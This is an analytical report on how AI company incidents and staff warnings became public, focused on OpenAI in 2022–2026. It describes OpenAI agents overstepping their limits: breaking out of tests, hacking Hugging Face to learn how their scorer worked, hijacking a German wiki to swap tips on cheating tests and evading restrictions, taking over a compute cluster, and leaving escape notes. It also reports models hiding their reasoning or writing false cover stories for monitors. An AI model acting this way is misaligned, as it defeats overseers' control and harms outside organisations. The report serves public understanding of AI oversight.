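OpenAI's directors had also heard about the test from an employee. According to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, the employee took Tasha McCauley, a director, aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places Microsoft's admission after the *New Yorker*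 investigation, but Senator Warren's office had already cited the admission in August 2024.

In the same letter, Warren's office observed that OpenAI staff seemed to raise safety concerns only after a product's release. GPT-4o, for example, came out in May 2024, and in July employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet the launch date. Futurism took the title of its article, *We basically failed at the process*, from one employee's assessment.

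An OpenAI representative gave a different account, reprinted in the Sun Journal. He said the testing team had realized in April that time would be short, rehearsed in advance, and agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. Both sides accept that the schedule was tight. A rushed test can still give the right result, so whether the tests were good enough depends on how staff ran them and what they found.

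Similar complaints followed in 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested its models rigorously for risks such as helping to make biological weapons. AIWI says the time for testing flagship models fell from months to days. The shorter time might reflect automation as well as haste, so it doesn't by itself show that the tests got worse.

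Employees have also accused OpenAI of breaking a public promise. In 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the *New Yorker* that the team got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

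The 20% OpenAI pledged was a share of the computing it had in mid-2023, while the four people seem to have meant a share of what it had at the time they were describing. If the total had grown tenfold, 20% of the old amount would equal 2% of the new one. But the team lasted less than a year, so growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI could settle how much computing the team received by publishing its usage records.

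Claims like these are much easier to judge than a general charge of recklessness, because the company set the standard itself and the only question is whether it met that standard, for example whether the board reviewed the test beforehand. A confirmed claim shows that the company broke its own rule, but not that the model was dangerous or that the rule would have caught a danger.

### The breach at OpenAI and Meta's chatbot rules

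In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told the board, and told all staff at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the police either, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

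The *New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after that meeting. OpenAI confirmed the breach and said it had fixed the underlying problem.

This is the clearest example of a concealed incident among the eleven, although OpenAI hid it only from people outside the company. Without an employee's disclosure, outsiders would probably never have found out unless the hacker had boasted about the theft or tried to sell the notes.

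The delay also gives a rough idea of how long AI staff keep a secret. If 500 people heard the announcement, one effective disclosure in 15 months is a leak rate of about 1 in 600 per person per year, roughly 400 times the figure Grimes used. The headcount is a guess and this is a single secret that came out, so the true rate could be far lower. But calling a reporter was much less dangerous for these employees than defecting was for Biopreparat staff.

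Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, responded to the breach with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He says he lost his job after raising these concerns. Fortune (2024) reports that the company denied any connection between the firing and the memo, and cites a report in The Information that it had accused him of leaking. OpenAI admits that the breach itself took place.

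Even after the disclosure, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check its belief that the hacker was acting alone. The police could not investigate because they hadn't heard about the crime.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist had approved the rulebook, according to AIWI's *Case Studies*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

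A parent or reporter could have posed as a child, as New Mexico's agents did on Meta's other services, and caught a chatbot talking this way, but Meta could then have called the reply a malfunction. The rulebook removed that excuse by showing that the company had considered such conversations and permitted them, though it could not show how many children had them.

AIWI lists the rulebook among 16 disclosures by anonymous sources between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most described specific practices. According to one, xAI sent no reports of child sexual abuse material in 2024 to the American centre that collects them, and did not act when its own safety staff raised concerns about such material. The first claim is easy to check with the centre, but checking the second requires xAI's staff or records. AIWI worked from published reports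 and did not ask the companies for their side. The counts may also reflect where reporters have the best sources.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He expected that AI systems could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power, and said that some people in the field believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

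Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Neither company replied immediately. Coxon said his fears were not a "marketing stunt", answering sceptics who think AI companies play up the dangers to make their products seem powerful. His resignation makes that suspicion less plausible in his case.

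Coxon reported no particular event that Anthropic or OpenAI had hidden. Both companies had already announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments. He added a recent insider's view of the companies' priorities. To test that view, an outsider would need examples, such as a safety measure that managers rejected because it would delay a launch.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the American news site Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

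The sources also made factual claims about internal tests. They said the models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to contain. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it.

Neither company denied the report in the replies that Axios published. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. These replies are consistent with what the sources said, but they don't confirm that any particular model deceived its testers.

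Accounts from two dozen people are good evidence that the worry is widespread in some teams. They don't show what most employees think, because the two companies have thousands of staff and reporters tend to hear from people who are worried. Some of the sources didn't work at either company, and several may have been describing the same test or repeating a colleague's account. Because Axios did not name them, readers can't tell who had seen the models at work.

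IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the employees who feared their leaders would put profit before safety were unnamed too. Outsiders already knew that the companies' best systems were not the ones on sale, because both companies had publicised mathematics done with unreleased models, so that part of the story needed little support from the employees.

Unlike the earlier complaints about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the warning reported by Axios came before the companies released the models, so officials could still act on it if they knew which models and tests it concerned. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. At a hearing, members of Congress could ask each employee which model was tested, when, and what the records show, and then ask the company for those records.

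## How incidents involving AI agents became public

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Casar and another Democratic congressman, Pat Ryan of New York, then wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). In September outside researchers published evidence of a similar case, in which other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring.

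An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long task with little supervision, such as writing and running code or using websites. Agents that get onto the internet leave traces on computers their developer doesn't control, much as Chernobyl left fallout in Sweden. Outsiders found many of these incidents, as people who trust outside detection would expect. But agents can also do damage inside the developer's systems, where outsiders can't see it.

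### Eight incidents and who spoke first

The table covers eight incidents in 2026 that involved agents from OpenAI.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems | From 12 May | One team saw signs in late May | 5 August | OpenAI |
| Agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses | 13 May | Part of it by 26 August | Part on 26 August, the rest in September | An outside researcher, for most of it |
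| Agents took over a German wiki | May and June | Weeks before September, by some accounts | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Agents used accounts on four other services | July | By 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for whose agents they were | Hugging Face |
| Agents took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | 13 to 19 July | 19 July | 5 August | OpenAI |
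| Agents misused RubyGems, a site for sharing code | Before September | After outsiders had found it | By September | Outside researchers |
| Agents disrupted Wikimedia's sites | Before October | Apparently only from outsiders | 5 October | Wikimedia |

Outside researchers were first to announce three of the incidents, OpenAI three, and the affected organisations two. No government was first to announce any of them, and nor was any insider, if an insider is a source whom a press report identifies as working for the company. Reuters, which broke several of these stories, usually described its sources as people "familiar with the matter". These could be employees, outside advisers, investigators or people at Hugging Face.

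OpenAI made its three disclosures after 21 July, when it had already admitted to the Hugging Face breach and was under pressure to explain it, so none was entirely unprompted. OpenAI also treats the four accounts as part of that breach. Counting them as one incident would leave seven incidents, only two of which the company revealed first.

The delays vary widely. Hugging Face announced the attack five days after it began. The public learned of the message board inside OpenAI after 85 days, and of the German wiki after three to four months. OpenAI took 105 days to disclose one part of the May probing, the theft of a user's login credential, and an outside researcher revealed the rest after about four months. Hugging Face had a security team watching its servers and a business to protect. The German wiki was largely dormant, and few people had reason to look at it.

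All eight cases involve OpenAI, but Anthropic's models also broke out of test environments that summer, so other developers' incidents may have become public in different ways. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). After July, outside researchers had a reason to look for OpenAI's agents in particular, which probably raised the number they found.

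### How the Hugging Face breach came out

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July the agents in these tests attacked Hugging Face. Its security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and on 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. The company apparently did not know whose system it was.

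OpenAI took four more days to connect the attack with its own test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the company's first alert to 19 July, when its monitoring picked up unusual activity on its internal systems. The next day, staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found in their investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. Working from a video of a talk by OpenAI, Willison says in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that the company learned from this reply that the attacker was its own system. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

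Accounts differ on when the two companies first made contact. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. But Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack.

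In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its servers, and said that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Both claims are true, because each company noticed a different part of what the agents were doing. But OpenAI did not mention that its alert had come six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Reuters made that delay public later in July, in a report that The Straits Times ran under the title *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Reuters' sources also said Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The timeline OpenAI published in August supports the report's main claim.

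Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers and needed no help to get them out, but it could not see the test they had come from or what else they had done. OpenAI had records of the test but did not understand them in time. People familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

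OpenAI would probably have made the connection even if Hugging Face had announced nothing, since its staff were already tracing the stolen credentials, but it is unclear how long that would have taken. Reuters could not establish what led OpenAI to search its logs, and two of its sources said the company realised its role only after Hugging Face's announcement. Without that announcement, OpenAI could also have settled the matter privately with Hugging Face.

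### What the outside evaluators could see

Neither company was well placed to give a trusted account of why the agents had done it. Hugging Face did not have the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI had a reputation to protect. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine some of its records. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August.

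They read about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and many had tasks that could not be solved. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and went ahead anyway.

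The evaluators also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had said the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but thought the scorer would reject them. Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its servers, which recorded only what the agents did there.

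OpenAI decided what the evaluators could investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. The difference is small in practice because nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own cluster, the quality of its safeguards and its response to the breach. The evaluators therefore could not say whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

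The evaluators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not run the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

OpenAI was generous in some ways. The original plan was a two-day visit, and the first set contained only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the evaluators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The evaluators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This meant they didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word that the records were complete.

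Many transcripts were far too long for the three evaluators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the reading. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model made mistakes that the evaluators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The evaluators saw no sign that it had lied but could not rule that out.

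OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The evaluators stated that, apart from cuts they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement has some credibility because they had seen the full records and could have refused to make it.

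The evaluators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worried that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledged that this had affected some of their wording and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but evaluators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to be.

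A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's page on the LessWrong forum, blamed OpenAI, not the evaluators, for these terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the kind of access the NTSB has after an air accident, required by law if necessary. The comparison is fair, because after the Alaska Airlines accident Boeing could not choose which weeks the NTSB examined or edit its findings.

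According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the relevant transcripts and talked in some depth to nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

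Before the incidents, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had each given the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal model, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR judged that agents could plausibly start small operations of their own inside a company, but could not protect those operations well against an effort to shut them down. The warning was sensible, but it concerned what agents might do, and discovering the events of May would have required someone to keep checking OpenAI's records after the assessment ended.

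### The German wiki and other discoveries by outsiders

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site in May and June 2026. They used it to swap advice on cheating in tests and avoiding OpenAI's restrictions.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that a moderator noticed the unwanted pages and began deleting them in June. The agents responded by making backup pages. Thousands of strange edits may look like ordinary spam to a moderator, and the public did not learn that AI agents were responsible until September.

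Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by agents. About half of the user names suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft cloud computers, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue was conclusive, since anyone can choose a user name and many companies use Microsoft's cloud. But OpenAI acknowledged the incident a day after Reuters reported it.

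OpenAI did not say when it had found out. Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The researchers had some evidence of their own in the site's logs, which showed visits by OpenAI employees after the agents had been there.

Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

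It is unclear whether any of these people were insiders. Nolan describes Reuters' sources as unnamed OpenAI employees whom executives had pressed to keep quiet, but Reuters called them people familiar with the matter. Even if they were employees, they did not lead anyone to the wiki, because the researchers had found the event and its probable cause from outside. The sources added what OpenAI's officials had known about the event and how they had handled it.

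OpenAI argued that the wiki did not belong in its report on the Hugging Face breach because the two were unrelated. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company published nothing separately. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI also said that its own disclosures needed to expand and that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been editing the site.

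No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, but European law may have. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Nolan reports that on 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, the Commission knew about the incident and left it to researchers to tell the public, much as Britain and the United States had kept Pasechnik's evidence to themselves.

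The other outside discoveries suggest that insiders can't reveal every incident. In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees realised their company's AI was responsible only after Nightingale had found the activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. If so, no employee could have disclosed it earlier, however willing or well protected.

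In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found the May probing of Hugging Face. He reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two users' accounts on 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Von Arx and a researcher at a security firm reviewed his evidence and agreed that it matched the agents' known behaviour. Nobody found signs that this attempt had succeeded.

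OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report covered the theft of a user's credential to reach a biology file, but the researchers told Reuters the probing seemed to go further than the report described. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the agents in May could have prevented the July breach. Hugging Face had not announced the probing either. It detected the July attack within days, but even a capable security team may miss an intruder who takes very little.

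Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), a consultant's blog post, says the foundation discovered this itself. Millions of requests cost money to handle, so an organisation is likely to investigate their source.

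### Incidents with no outside victim

Two of the eight incidents, the message board and the takeover of a computing cluster, took place inside OpenAI's systems. Nobody outside lost data or had to clean up a server, so no outside victim could report them. The tests of unreleased models that Axios's sources described in November seem to be of this kind too.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the message board. In late May, a team saw agents using it and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day the company opened a security incident. Staff removed the access they knew about and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board. But the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Within days, agents had built a new board and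 were using it to plan the attack on Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums this up as a failure to act on warning signs. Information also failed to spread within the company. The team that saw the board in May knew something that would have helped the people dealing with the outage in July, and possibly Hugging Face, though the team may not have understood its importance.

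The public heard about the board because agents later attacked another company. The breach forced OpenAI to investigate, and the company traced the agents' behaviour back to May. On 5 August, it described the board and the cluster takeover at the Black Hat security conference, and three weeks later it disclosed the late-May sighting. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the company would have had much less reason to publish any of this. It might have published anyway, since it sometimes releases research on its models' misbehaviour, but it could have chosen what to include and when.

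Insiders may have been the first to reveal part of this. In the July report carried by The Straits Times, three sources said an agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. One source said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters did not say whether the sources worked at OpenAI, so they don't count as insiders in the table. But they spoke before the Black Hat talk, about events that hardly anyone outside the company could have seen. If even one was an employee, the table's count of zero insiders is wrong for the type of incident where insiders matter most.

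Some incidents fall in between, because agents affect an outsider who never notices. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents used accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts they only read information. An owner who finds nothing missing or changed has little to report. The public knows about these accounts because OpenAI found them in its records and disclosed them on 28 July. OpenAI also said that agents had entered a few accounts during other tests and that it was notifying the affected services.

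Evaluators could in principle check incidents that have no victim, since all the evidence is in the developer's records. But the terms OpenAI set for METR excluded both the May incidents in training and the takeover of its cluster, and the evaluators did not see the company's own report before it was published. OpenAI researchers did tell them that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Only OpenAI's staff can find out how many boards there were and what the agents used them for.

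## What encourages or stops AI company staff from speaking

The OpenAI employees who know most about its agents now have a reason to be careful about whom they tell. On 1 October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext to punish them for pressing safety concerns or for working with outsiders.

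### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, used leaked information to report that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation. The fullest account of the investigation is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

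Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR read the agents' logs, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had messaged him on Signal, an encrypted app, and set the messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

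OpenAI has described the offence only in general terms. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

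The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons.

- **Korbak** says a manager told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
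- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had been seeking an agreement among companies not to build models that hide their reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, removed company secrets before sharing it, and talked about it with a board member and a senior executive.
- **Wang** says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had needed access for earlier work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it at once. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the charge against her unclear.

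All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI was looking for a leak, or that Korbak's job included working with METR. It is still unclear what information, if any, the three mishandled. OpenAI has not published its findings, and Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing. Neither side can use the deleted chats as evidence. But other parts of the researchers' accounts should have left records at OpenAI, such as Wang's request to the IT staff and Balesni's permission to talk to Greenblatt. A lawsuit could force the company to produce those records.

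Until then the evidence fits several explanations. Employers often keep personnel matters private, so OpenAI's vagueness doesn't show that it is hiding a bad motive, but the vagueness does make the accusation impossible to check. Even Balesni has allowed for an innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports him saying that part of him wished it were just a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

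The dismissals could silence other employees whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is reasonable if staff don't know which conversations are allowed. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the researchers' letter, which asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations.

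### Why OpenAI guards its secrets

OpenAI has good reasons to worry about spies and leaks. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, gives several examples. In October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. In July, three researchers from a security company used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's main code repository. In January, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China.

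A leak could also make AI more dangerous. If Astra's technique improves a model while hiding some of its reasoning, competitors may copy the technique once they learn how it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but said he was worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A safety researcher who wanted to prevent such a race might therefore agree that the design should stay secret.

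For years, though, some OpenAI staff thought the company guarded its secrets too loosely. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to the main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and in August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security. These measures make theft harder, but they also mean fewer employees can notice problems outside their own team. Haugen could collect research from across Facebook only because the company let most of its staff read it.

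Employees can give many warnings without disclosing anything a competitor could use. For example, they can report that agents escaped from a test, and when managers found out, without explaining how the model works. The dispute at OpenAI was harder because the danger the researchers wanted to discuss was the design itself.

### What an employee stands to lose

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, and employees who resign or lose their jobs normally forfeit any that has not vested. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI, told Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He had worked there for four of the six months required of staff.

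Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's value, although he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but was worried about what competition would make it do later.

Coxon would have lost little but time by waiting two months. Many employees have no such date to wait for, because equity commonly vests in instalments over several years and another instalment is always coming. OpenAI's old exit agreements also put vested equity at risk. The company has dropped that threat, but unvested equity can still discourage staff from resigning.

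Confidentiality agreements remain in force after an employee leaves, but American law makes exceptions. An employee may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, and SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the SEC. Neither exception covers a conversation with a journalist or an independent safety researcher.

In a leak investigation, the employer may treat ordinary caution as evidence of guilt. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. But they also delete messages that might clear the person who used them. Refusing to unlock a personal phone may look like guilt too, though an employee who agrees may expose colleagues who wrote in confidence.

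Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" in early 2024 and fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov that April over alleged leaks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. If he is right, OpenAI staff can lose their jobs even for informally asking outsiders for comments.

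Foreign employees who are fired have less time to find another job. Someone in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A court might later rule the dismissal unlawful, but the employee may already have moved abroad with their family.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher with a reputation for leaking may struggle to find similar work. Safety organisations may hire them, as METR has since hired Greenblatt, but usually can't match a frontier developer's pay. An employer's public accusation can also hurt someone's job prospects even if it is false, because other employers can't easily tell who is right. In early 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated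 against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

### What the law protects

Many dangers that worry AI staff break no law, so traditional whistleblower protection often doesn't apply. California already protected employees who reported a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, added protection for some employees who report a danger. The table compares SB 53 with the European rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress.

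| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, failures to deal with a specific danger, and security weaknesses |
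| Told to whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside with power to act | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | The federal government, or someone inside with power to act |
| After retaliation | The employee can sue, ask for a court order and recover legal fees | The employer must justify its action; national courts can order compensation | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; remedies include the job back and double the lost pay |
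| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Still a bill in November 2026 |

SB 53's new protection covers a narrow group of staff, and the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. Contractors may not be protected, nor may engineers who discover such a danger but don't work on safety.

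The other route under SB 53 may be more useful because the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own published rules may therefore also be breaking the law. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without consulting the joint safety board, an employee could report only a breach of an internal arrangement. A similar failure today could be a legal violation if the developer's published framework required the review.

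It is uncertain whether SB 53 protects Balesni, Korbak and Wang. The law may well cover the kind of jobs they had, and complaints to executives about a loss of monitoring might count if they concerned a specific and substantial danger. But the law does not list METR or Greenblatt among the recipients of protected complaints. If the researchers could show that a protected complaint contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That would require much more detail than its public statements have given.

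European law covers many more people and protects disclosure to a wider range of recipients. Someone can go public and remain protected if they reported to the authorities and got no proper response within the time limit, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the rules. An employee who knew that a developer had missed the deadline for reporting a serious incident would have a good case, but one who thought the whole industry was moving too fast would not.

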